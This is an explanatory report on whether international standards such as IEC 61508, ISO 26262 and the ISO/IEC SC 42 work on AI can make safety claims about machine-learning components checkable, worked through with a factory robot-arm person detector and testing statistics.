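# Can International Technical Standards Make Machine-Learning Safety Claims Trustworthy Across Sectors?

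## What makes a safety claim trustworthy, and what can a standard add?

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised organisation sets down common terms, methods or requirements, so that strangers can build, test and buy things on the same basis. Engineers have long relied on standards to argue that a brake, a pacemaker or a factory machine is safe enough to use. Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, is now used in cars, medical devices and industrial machinery. Its developers also make safety claims, and the question is how far international standards can let outsiders check those claims in any industry.

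Suppose a robot arm works inside a fenced area of a factory, which people sometimes have to enter to clear a jam. A camera covers the floor, and its software, which has learned to recognise people from a large set of pictures, signals the arm to stop when it detects someone. Engineers call such software a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training data. The firm that sells the detector tells the factory's owner that it is safe.

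Nobody can check that sentence. It gives no miss rate, though every detector eventually misses someone. It doesn't specify the conditions, such as whether it is the day or night shift, or whether the person is an upright adult or someone crouching behind a pallet. It also gives no version number, which matters because the firm retrains the software every few months, and a retrained detector is in effect a new part with the same name.

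A checkable claim, with made-up figures, would be that version 3.2, with this camera at a height of four metres and the hall lights on, fails to stop the arm within half a second in at most one of every 10,000 entries by an adult on foot. With 40 entries a day and 250 working days, that is at most one miss a year. A miss hurts someone only if the arm is moving and the person is within reach, so this is not yet a claim about harm. If one miss in twenty meets those conditions, the factory can expect at most one dangerous encounter from this cause every twenty years. That fraction depends on the factory's layout and habits, which the software firm does not control. A safety claim therefore has to cover the whole system where it is used, and the term here means a statement that a system, in stated conditions, causes harm at no more than a stated rate or level.

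*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by a National Academies committee of US experts, compares two numbers that show why a safety claim cannot rest on the learned component alone. A leading image classifier is 97.0 percent accurate on ImageNet, a widely used set of test pictures, while the committee gives an error rate of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, as a common baseline for safety-critical systems with an algorithmic component. The comparison is rough. The accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper, and the summary gives the error rate without a unit, so it could be per picture, per hour or per demand on the system. But the gap is so wide that the unit hardly matters. In the factory above, a detector that missed 3 percent of entries would miss more than one person a day. The committee's solution is to design the system to reach the required rate even though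 the learned component does not, for instance by adding radar, or by having the component report its own uncertainty so that the system can take precautions when the uncertainty is high.

### Four tests

In this report, a safety claim is trustworthy if it is precise, it rests on relevant evidence, somebody independent has checked it, and it is still true of the system in use. These four working tests are the report's own and don't come from a standard, but they overlap with how standards writers use the word "trustworthy". *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) follows the ISO/IEC specification TS 5723 and treats trustworthiness as a system's ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The four tests apply instead to a single claim about a system, which makes it easier to see where something has gone wrong.

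The rewritten sentence about version 3.2 is fairly precise, though it doesn't settle whether an adult on a bicycle counts. Gathering evidence for it is harder. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent entries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is no higher than one in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 entries without a miss, which brings that chance down to 5 percent. At 40 entries per working day, that would take three years, but the firm retrains the model every few months. The firm could stage the entries, but they would have to resemble real ones. Thirty thousand frames of video would not count as 30,000 independent entries, because at 25 frames a second they amount to twenty minutes of footage, possibly of one engineer in one jacket. Specialists call the general problem distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test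 a model and the data it receives in use.

An independent checker gains nothing from a good result and has enough access to find a bad one. The checker needs version 3.2 itself, the test method and some say over the test entries, not just the firm's summary. As for the last test, a claim can become outdated even if nobody changes the software, for example when a forklift knocks the camera a few degrees to the left, or when winter comes and everyone wears hooded coats.

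A claim can pass all four tests and still describe a machine that performs badly. The claim "This detector misses one entry in three" may be precise, well supported, independently checked and current. Passing the tests gives people reason to believe the miss rate, but someone still has to decide whether it is low enough.

### Two senses of safety

The National Academies committee uses "safety" to mean protecting people, property and the environment from physical harm, as most safety standards do. The phrase "AI safety" covers much more. The committee says the public associates it with privacy, security, fairness, economic inequality and ethics. It leaves these wider concerns outside its scope but adds that they may well deserve urgent attention.

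For chatbots and other general-purpose models, "safety" usually has the wider sense. Raza and colleagues include harmful outputs, misuse, resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), dangerous capabilities and leaks of private data. Their framework leaves out robots and real-time control because they judge the instruments for measuring those immature. The National Academies committee did not focus on purely digital systems such as chatbots. The camera detector therefore falls within the committee's subject but outside that of Raza and colleagues, though both documents are about trusting machine learning.

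The thresholds also differ greatly. Under the rules of Raza and colleagues, an AI agent drops to the lowest safety band when its rate of unsafe actions reaches 20 percent. Nobody would set a threshold that high for a machine guard. Part of the reason is that safety in the wider sense is harder to define precisely. Two careful raters can disagree over whether a chatbot's answer about medication was harmful, whereas a crushed hand needs little definition.

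### What a standard can fix

A standard can define the terms used in a safety claim. If "entry", "miss" and "person" have agreed meanings, the firm and the factory's owner read the claim the same way. This makes the claim more precise and helps a little with independent checking, because the checker no longer has to guess what the firm meant.

A standard can also specify a method of measurement, including how to stage entries and how many, how to count a late stop, and how to report the uncertainty. This helps most with the test of evidence, and it makes independent checking practical because a second laboratory can repeat the procedure. But a shared method can be wrong everywhere it is used, and agreement among laboratories does not show that a metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Raza and colleagues put validity first among their principles, ahead of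 reliability and reproducibility.

A process standard requires an organisation to keep records of the training data, log every change, retest after retraining, and investigate each miss. It is the best tool available for keeping a claim true over time, and the records give a checker something to inspect. But a firm can follow every step and still ship a detector that misses one entry in ten.

A performance threshold sets the number a system must meet. IEC 61508, the general standard for systems whose protective functions must work when needed, has four such grades, called safety integrity levels. A threshold gives precision a target and settles by agreement the question of how low is low enough, which the four tests leave open. It provides no evidence that a system meets the target, so without a method for showing this, anyone can claim to meet it.

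### Who votes, and how a draft becomes a standard

Two organisations in Geneva publish the international standards that matter most here. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works across nearly all fields, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has had a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42, since 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), SC 42 had 49 participating countries, 26 observing countries, more than 800 experts, 40 published projects and 61 active ones.

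In a joint committee of ISO and IEC, each country has one vote and companies have none. The procedure is set out in the two organisations' rule book, the Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The current edition is the first to give them a single set of rules, and ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the date it would enter into force. Participating members (P-members) must vote and contribute, while observing members (O-members) may comment and attend. The experts who write the text sit in working groups, and many outside organisations may comment but not vote. For SC 42, ISO's list of these organisations includes Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks.

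A new standard starts as a proposal, which needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members that vote and, in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them willing to supply experts. A working group writes a draft, and the committee comments on successive versions until its chair judges that there is consensus. Under the Directives, consensus does not require unanimity, only that no important party maintains its opposition on a substantial point. Every national body, whether or not it belongs to the committee, then has twelve weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. If the draft passes but needs technical changes, the usual next step is a final draft and a second vote of six weeks. If the project does not reach that final stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of a year, the central office cancels it.

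At both votes, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments do not count. When only P-members vote, the second condition is stricter. If all 49 of SC 42's P-members voted and nobody else did, 33 votes in favour would meet the first condition, but 13 "no" votes with technical comments would be enough to block the draft. That makes it fairly hard to publish a strict number that a sizeable minority of countries dislikes.

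ISO and IEC also publish documents that need less agreement. Under the Directives the main types compare as follows.

| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Vote to publish | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members voting, at most a quarter of all votes against | Up to 5 years at first, up to 12 after each confirmation |
| Technical specification (TS) | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Same as a standard |
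| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Yes | Simple majority of P-members voting | 6 years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical report (TR) | No | Simple majority of P-members voting | Same as a standard |

Committees choose a technical specification when the subject is still developing, or when a draft standard has failed to win enough votes. They can use a publicly available specification to meet an urgent market need or to adopt a text from an outside organisation. Two competing specifications on the same subject may coexist. A technical report only gives information and sets no requirements, so a firm's claim to "comply with" one is meaningless.

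The international guidance closest to the detector example began as a technical report, which contains no requirements. SC 42 and the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508 published the report, which covers AI in safety functions. In the 2025 plan, their joint group aimed to follow it with a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, and then to discuss turning those into a full standard.

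### One standard for everyone, or one for each industry

SC 42 writes horizontal standards, meant for all sectors. A sector, or vertical, standard covers a single field such as road vehicles, medical devices or machinery, and a different committee usually writes it. For the robot arm, both are needed: a horizontal standard could define a miss rate and how to report it, and a machinery standard could set how quickly an arm must stop and how close a person may come before it does. The National Academies committee calls coordination between the two kinds essential. SC 42's liaison list includes some channels for it, since the ISO committees on machinery safety and robotics and the IEC committee on medical equipment can see SC 42's documents.

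### Who does the checking

Checking that a product, process or organisation meets a standard is called conformity assessment, and it is separate from publishing the standard. The maker can do the checking itself and declare the result. In certification, an outside body that neither makes nor buys the product checks it and confirms the result in writing. An accreditation body, often a national one, examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Some laws attach consequences to meeting a standard, as the EU does with those it calls harmonised standards.

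The factory's owner needs to know what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate against it applies to the software firm's management, so it could be accurate even if version 3.2 missed one entry in ten. In the year to September 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify such management systems. For AI systems themselves, SC 42 had only recently set up a joint group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, and work on certification schemes had only reached a project for a high-level framework.

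## How did one safety standard come to serve many industries?

IEC 61508 is the main precedent for a safety standard that covers every industry. In the 1980s factories and process plants were giving protective tasks to computers. The IEC decided that the people responsible for these systems needed guidance (Fenton and Neil, 1998, *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*). The certification company exida traces much of the text to an American committee, ISA 84, and a German standard, VDE 0801. It also credits accident studies by Britain's Health and Safety Executive with promoting the idea of managing safety over a system's whole life. National committees approved the first edition in 1998, and the second, from 2010, is in force. Three of its seven parts set general, hardware and software requirements, a fourth defines terms, and the others give guidance.

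IEC 61508 is a basic safety publication, so other technical committees should draw on it, wherever it applies, when they write their own standards. But its requirements become part of a sector's standard only if that sector's committee refers to them or includes them (IEC, 2010). Engineers can also apply IEC 61508 directly in fields that have no standard of their own.

### The machine, the function and the life cycle

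The standard's terms are general enough to apply to a boiler, a crane or a railway signal. In the factory with the robot arm, the arm is the equipment under control, meaning the thing that can hurt someone. Stopping the arm when a person enters is a safety function. The camera, the computer behind it and the relay that cuts the motor's power form the safety-related system that performs this function. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such functions working when needed. An electric shock from the camera's power supply is also a hazard, but the standard does not cover it.

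The safety life cycle divides the work into sixteen phases. In the early phases, the firm describes the arm and its surroundings, works out how the arm could injure people, decides how much the risk must fall, and splits that reduction between the camera system and other measures, such as fences. Planning, building and installation follow. The firm then validates the installed system by checking it against the requirements set at the start. The last phases cover operation and repair, modification, and decommissioning.

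To claim conformity, a firm must show that it has met every relevant requirement. A note in the draft general part of the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) gives the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as one way to do this.

### Worn parts and wrong designs

Ron Bell, a former chair of IEC's working group on functional safety, distinguishes failures caused by physical faults, such as wear, from systematic failures. A relay whose contacts weld together after years of switching is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but records of thousands of relays give a failure rate that a designer can use in calculations. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, installation or maintenance. If a programmer drew the camera's watch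 zone from last year's floor plan, every copy of the system will miss people who come in by the new gate, every time.

Random and systematic failures need different remedies. A second relay in series helps a great deal against welded contacts, but a second computer running the same program with the same floor plan would repeat any error in either. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) also lists common cause faults, which disable several supposedly separate parts together, as when one power surge destroys both relays. IEC 61508 requires a calculated probability for random hardware failures and prescribes ways of working to guard against systematic ones.

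### From a tolerable risk to a SIL

The four safety integrity levels (SILs) specify how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected. If the function has to act no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often, or continuously, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

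| SIL | Rarely used function: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Frequently used or continuous function: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the factory has a second robot cell, which people enter only once every two years on average, or 0.5 times a year. Suppose also that 4 percent of entries would cause a serious injury if nothing stopped the arm, and that the tolerable rate is one such injury in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year. (These figures are invented.) Without protection, the cell would cause 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 serious injuries a year. The safety function may therefore fail on at most 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, or 5 in 10,000, which is in the range of SIL 3.

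Each grade covers a range of failure rates, so a safety claim should state the rate as well as the grade. A function that failed on 9 in 10,000 demands would still be within SIL 3, but it would allow a serious injury about every 55,000 years, nearly twice the tolerable rate. The grade needed also depends on what else protects people. If a locked gate kept out nine of every ten people who would otherwise walk in, the camera system could fail on 5 in 1,000 demands, and SIL 2 would be enough. The whole calculation depends on the 4 percent, which somebody has to estimate.

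The first cell, which people enter 40 times a day, belongs in the right-hand column. Someone would soon enter after its detector broke, so how often people are in danger depends largely on how often the detector breaks. If every breakdown injured someone before anyone noticed the fault, the function could break down only once in 100,000 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. That is close to 10⁻⁹, the lowest target IEC permits for a single system, because it doubts that complex electronics can currently do better. A sensible designer would add a separate safeguard.

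### What each industry kept and changed

IEC wrote the standard partly so that other committees could use it to develop sector standards, which is one of its main stated goals. The standard does not set the SIL for any particular function, because that takes detailed knowledge of the sector.

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, use IEC 61511, which keeps the life cycle and SILs of IEC 61508. *A few reminders about IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 standards*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, explains how IEC 61511 redefines functional safety for these plants. The equipment under control becomes the process and its ordinary control system, and the protective electronics become a "safety instrumented system", one of several layers of protection.

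IEC 62061, *Safety of machinery*, also keeps the SILs, but its main body covers only functions in frequent or continuous use and leaves complex programmable electronics to IEC 61508. The seldom-entered robot cell therefore falls outside the main body. The 2021 edition extended the standard to non-electrical technologies, and the version consolidated in March 2026 also sets requirements for the independence of the people who verify software (IEC, 2026).

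ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It replaces the safety integrity levels (SILs) with four grades of its own, which take into account whether a driver could still avoid the accident. The railway and nuclear power industries have their own versions too.

Aviation has its own software standard, DO-178C, which assigns a level of rigour according to how severe the consequences of a failure would be. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, explains that DO-178C leaves the safety analysis to other documents. The standard also does not accept statistical failure rates for software. Medicine is a less clear case. Slides from IEC (2022) list medical devices as typical examples of safety-related systems, but IEC 61508's horizontal function does not apply to medical equipment that complies with the separate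 IEC 60601 series.

Component makers have a commercial reason to favor a common parent standard. They can sell a sensor or controller developed under IEC 61508 in several sectors, often after an assessment by an outside body, according to the software company Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025). But under the draft third edition, applying the standard to a part does not give that part a final SIL. For example, a factory's stopping function does not become SIL 3 just because it uses a camera that its maker advertises as suitable for SIL 3.

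### The dispute over software

A function must meet three requirements to achieve its SIL. Its calculated probability of dangerous hardware failure must be low enough, it must have enough redundancy, and its parts must have enough systematic capability, a grade for how well their makers guarded against design mistakes. Software doesn't wear out, so it falls under the third requirement. IEC 61508 recommends techniques for each phase of software development, and the recommendations change with the SIL.

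Fenton and Neil studied a draft of the standard, then numbered IEC 1508. One of its tables highly recommended validation by an independent person at SIL 1 and by an independent organisation at SIL 4. They argued that such a recommendation implied a prediction, since nobody would recommend a technique without believing that it made the target more likely to be met. But the draft gave no figure for how much more likely, and no supporting data. The assessor had to combine dozens of these recommendations mentally to decide whether the software had achieved the required failure rate.

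Fenton and Neil also compared software standards with the British standard for pushchairs, an ordinary product. All 28 of its requirements concern the pushchair itself, and 11 concern how it performs in use. In a British defence standard for safety-critical software, 88 of 115 requirements concerned the development process and none concerned the finished software's behaviour in use. IEC 1508 also had far more process than product requirements. Some were hard to check at all, such as the rule that source code should be "readable, understandable, and testable". After reviewing the literature and some company standards, Fenton and Neil found no evidence that any existing software standard was effective. They were more worried that the standards' wording would prevent anyone from finding out whether they were.

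Their evidence is old, and they did call IEC 1508 more objective than most of its rivals. But Graydon and Holloway, who organised a workshop on the problem in 2014, still saw little compelling evidence that DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 works. In their view, relying on such a standard is an experiment in which people learn only afterwards whether the systems are safe, and may never learn unless someone collects the right data. Committees also rarely publish their reasons for expecting each requirement to improve safety, which makes it hard to test a technique or drop one that no longer helps. In his doctoral thesis at the University of York, Osborne (2024) judged that past attempts to improve software safety practice seem to have been largely ineffective. He suspects that they missed the real obstacles, but he doesn't argue that the existing tools are necessarily deficient.

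The defenders' formal reply is in the standard itself. IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and says that its requirements for them rest on industrial experience and judgement. But it allows a firm that has met all the requirements to claim that a function meets its target failure rate. The claim is therefore a convention, supported by calculation for random hardware failures but by the collective opinion of experienced engineers for software.

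*The Use of Formal Methods*, a textbook chapter on proving properties of software mathematically, gives the usual justification for the emphasis on process, which is partly that statistics cannot, in practice, show software to be as safe as people need. The arithmetic supports this for functions with the strictest targets. To be 95 percent confident of a rate below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, a firm would need about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, of operation without one. For the seldom-entered cell, though, showing a rate below 5 failures in 10,000 demands with the same confidence takes about 6,000 independent demands without a failure. The firm could stage that many if it could make them realistic. The case for trusting process instead of testing is therefore much weaker for rarely used functions at SIL 3 and below than for continuous ones at SIL 4.

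Defenders also point to the good safety record of industries that follow such standards. Graydon and Holloway find this unconvincing, because careful firms might be both safer and more likely to conform, and because accidents are often too rare to measure the effect. They take more seriously the possibility that standards work indirectly, by teaching good habits, keeping incompetent firms out, or giving assessors grounds to refuse a bad design. These effects could make software safer without ensuring that it meets the SIL's numerical target.

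IEC 61508 is easier to defend against the criticism that it is too general. Fenton and Neil compared a standard for all software to a single standard for "transportation systems" that covered bicycles, ships and aeroplanes and set one reliability target for them all. Such a target would be absurd, but IEC 61508 doesn't set one. It supplies a shared scale and method, and each sector decides how much safety its functions need. The analogy applies more strongly to the software techniques, which the standard recommends by SIL with little regard to what the software does.

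*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes a way to connect the process a standard requires with failure rates. It treats following that process as grounds for confidence that the software contains no faults. If an assessor is justifiably 90 percent sure of that, the software has at least a 90 percent chance of never failing, however long it runs. The difficulty is justifying the 90 percent, and the paper offers the theory for experimental testing.

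### The third edition

IEC sent the draft third edition to national committees in February 2025 and closed that vote in May. Voting on the final text closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), which still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). On that timetable, the 2010 edition stays in force to the end of 2026.

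Most of the changes tighten working practice. For the software part, IEC (2026) lists new requirements on the tools that programmers use and on regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The general part sets levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and audit, and distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the systematic capability that its parts achieve. A revised annex covers "proven in use" arguments, which rest on a product's service history. None of the listed changes attaches a measured failure rate to a software technique, and the 2025 draft still contains the clause that lets a firm claim the target rate by meeting the requirements. The draft also clarifies how the standard applies to AI. It sorts AI software into three classes, accepts class I under the standard's own requirements, and covers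 class II only with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

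## Why do learned components not fit the older safety standards?

IEC 61508 deals with software mainly by setting out how people should write it. A team specifies what the program must do, writes code to match, checks the code against each requirement and fixes the faults it finds. Much of that routine doesn't apply to a neural network, which is a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs match labelled examples. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) checked nine standards, reports and laws against five weaknesses of such networks, including poor performance on unfamiliar data. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle version of IEC 61508, doesn't explicitly mention neural networks. They judged that even the newer documents don't fully cover the weaknesses.

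### Examples in place of a specification

A programmer can write a rule that stops a robot arm when something crosses a yellow line, and a reviewer can find the code that does it. Nobody can write such a rule for recognising a person, so the firm collects pictures and annotators draw a box around each person in them. The National Academies' 2025 study concludes that these labelled pictures are the component's specification. That specification always has gaps, because no firm can photograph every combination of posture, clothing and light. It can also contain mistakes. An annotator who overlooks a worker half hidden by a pallet has in effect specified that the arm should keep moving.

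For inputs that fall between training examples, safety depends on assuming that a picture between two training pictures will produce an answer between theirs. The committee warns that this smoothness is hard to achieve with some learning methods.

The committee's remedy is to write requirements for the data. The firm would state how many examples it needs and how they must vary, for instance in height, clothing and lighting. To estimate the number, it can train on increasing amounts of data, plot the accuracy and extrapolate to its target. Separate teams can draw up the requirements, and agreement between them is some evidence that the requirements are right. A reviewer could check all of this except whether the list of requirements is complete. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since ten kinds of variation with five values each give nearly ten million.

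Tracing a failure back to its cause is harder too. A neural network follows a precise sequence of instructions, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, but no instruction stands for "crouching". If the detector misses a crouching worker, an engineer has no line of code to correct. She instead adds pictures and retrains the network, which can change how it handles everyone else. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even in ordinary programs a repair may introduce a worse fault, and that only a long run without failure can show that it hasn't. Every repair by retraining carries this risk. The committee wants tools that trace an error to particular training data or to a departure from the intended conditions, but it found such tracing virtually impossible so far for the largest models,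 which have billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

### Errors that gather in rare conditions

IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, and a learned component's misses fit neither category well. A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so its misses are systematic. But the standard relies on careful work to prevent or remove systematic faults, and a network keeps some errors however carefully the team works.

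A learned vision component's errors have a rate, as the failures of worn relays do, but the rate depends on what the camera is looking at. Butler and Finelli (1993) explained this for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program is either correct or incorrect for a given input, and its failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably.

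Training usually minimises the average error, which favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose 1 percent of entries are by someone crouching, and the detector misses 1 percent of those but never misses anyone upright. Its overall miss rate is one in 10,000. If a faulty conveyor then jams every day and crouching entries rise to 20 percent, the miss rate becomes one in 500 with no change to the software. The people it misses are also the ones clearing jams, close to the arm. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers have generally worked on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

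This change in the mix is one of the committee's three causes of distribution shift. It occurs, for example, when a firm trains a medical imaging system on patients at a university hospital and sells it to a veterans' hospital. Another cause is training data that leave out part of the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The third is simulation, which firms often need for rare and dangerous events but which never quite matches reality.

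The committee proposes dividing the operational domain into scenarios and setting an error target for each, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm. This prevents good results with upright people from hiding bad ones with crouching people. It also requires much more testing, because each scenario needs its own evidence.

Some errors come from shortcuts, where a network relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as important evidence for a bear. If everyone in the factory's training pictures wears an orange vest, the detector might miss a visitor in a grey coat. Testing it on more pictures from the same factory would not reveal this, because the people in them wear vests too. Engineers can look for shortcuts by changing the backgrounds or by using tools that highlight the parts of a picture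 that led to an answer. But the committee calls such explanation tools labour-intensive, and a tester has to suspect the vests before changing them in the pictures.

### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, seems to offer a way around these gaps because a proof covers every input in a stated region, rather than the single input a test covers. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines a network as locally robust at a correctly classified picture x₀ if it gives the same answer for every picture x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, meaning every picture that differs from x₀ by no more than a small amount ε.

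That suits attacks in which someone alters a picture slightly to fool the network, but it helps the factory much less. A forklift that knocks the camera a few degrees to the left changes a large share of the pixels at once, which takes the new picture far outside the region. The committee makes the same point about weather and adds that it isn't clear how to specify formally that a picture contains a car.

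Model size is the other obstacle. On evidence to the end of 2024, the committee judged verification methods to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. Newer work has narrowed the gap in places. *Veriphi* (2026) reports proofs for a model with 105.8 million parameters that assigns aircraft transport equipment to flights and racks. The method proved the model robust to changes of 5 percent in four of ten sampled problems, taking 2.6 seconds per problem on average. This shows that proofs are possible for some models of that size, but ten problems are a small sample, and scheduling equipment is a different task from interpreting camera images.

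*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. The competition's scoring rules also show that verification tools can be wrong. A tool earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for an incorrect one, and the organisers generally did not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagreed, the organisers did not accept a claim that a property failed unless the tool produced an input that broke it.

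Littlewood and Strigini identified a deeper limit in 1993. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real factory. Even a correct proof for each of a thousand photographs would not give the probability that the system misses the next person who walks in.

### 97 percent and one in a billion

Without such a proof, the firm has to rely on testing, and the committee's contrast between 97 percent accuracy and an error rate of one in a billion suggests how far it still is from that rate. The gap is real, but the accuracy is measured per picture, whereas safety engineers normally state a figure like one in a billion per hour. In civil transport aircraft, for example, one in a billion per hour is the limit on catastrophic failure conditions, and Littlewood and Strigini note that this limit excludes software faults.

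Butler and Finelli give a formula for converting a failure rate per input into a failure rate per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If each wrong answer counted as a failure, a limit of one failure in a billion hours would allow an error rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per picture. A 3 percent error rate would be about a trillion times too high.

But a person crossing the factory floor appears in dozens of pictures, and one good detection in time is enough. Errors in successive pictures are far from independent, because a pallet that hides someone in one picture usually hides them in the next. If they were independent, ten pictures in a row would all miss the person about six times in 10¹⁶. The true gap therefore depends on the system and on how its errors are correlated, and nobody can calculate it from the two published numbers.

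### What testing can show

After n independent trials without a failure, a firm can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. The rule holds because the probability of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3.

For the rarely entered robot cell, with its limit of 5 failures in 10,000 demands, that means 6,000 representative entries. At one minute each, the test would take 100 hours. Allowing one miss would raise the number of entries to about 9,500. For a function with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the same rule requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand machines running the same version day and night would need about 340 years.

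Butler and Finelli found the same kind of barrier in 1993, before deep networks were used in cars. For a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated that testers should expect to wait over a million years for the first failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement did not help, because finding the last important fault would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

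They allowed one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs and that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, and to 16 months for one that receives one a day. The seldom-entered cell is therefore much easier to test than the cell that people enter 40 times a day.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which updates an observer's prior beliefs with evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who sees t hours without a failure should give even odds to another t hours without one. Someone who wants a median of a billion hours to the next failure must therefore see a billion failure-free hours or begin with strong beliefs. Engineers do have such beliefs, backed by analysis, but Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and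 the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses showing accidents to be improbable enough are often wrong. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

None of this sets a fixed limit on testing. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected that other writers had attributed such a limit to them, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000 per demand. They held that the limit depends on the system, the budget and the evidence available. By then, faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, so the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the check on each answer were correct. The simulator is a particular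 concern for a learned component, because the detector may behave differently with simulated people than with real ones.

The validity of the 6,000-entry test also depends on when the firm sets the detector's threshold and how it counts results after a miss. A detector usually produces a score, and the arm stops when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the firm. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that choosing this threshold after the test can make the detector look more reliable than it is. If the firm retrains the detector after a miss, it could discard the old results and start counting again, or keep both the failure and the earlier successes and assume that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that the second approach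 is more conservative. Even that approach assumes that the repair made nothing worse, which is doubtful after retraining.

### Three detectors instead of one

The textbook chapter *Safety* advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and build a safe system around it. The obvious way to do this is to add detectors. Suppose three detectors each miss 3 percent of entries, and the arm stops if any of them reports a person. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 of entries, or 27 in a million. This is well below the limit of 5 in 10,000 for the seldom-entered cell.

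Now suppose a tenth of each detector's misses come from causes that affect all three. The detectors would then all miss the same 0.3 percent of entries, six times the tolerable rate, and independent misses would add almost nothing. To meet the target, at most about one miss in 60 could be shared.

Detectors can fail together without sharing a fault. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separately built versions tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose 5 percent of entries are hard, for example because someone is crouching in poor light. Each detector misses 60 percent of the hard entries and none of the easy ones, so it again misses 3 percent overall. Even if the detectors err independently on the hard entries, all three miss together in 0.05 × 0.6³ of cases, or about 1 in 100, which is 400 times the rate under full independence.

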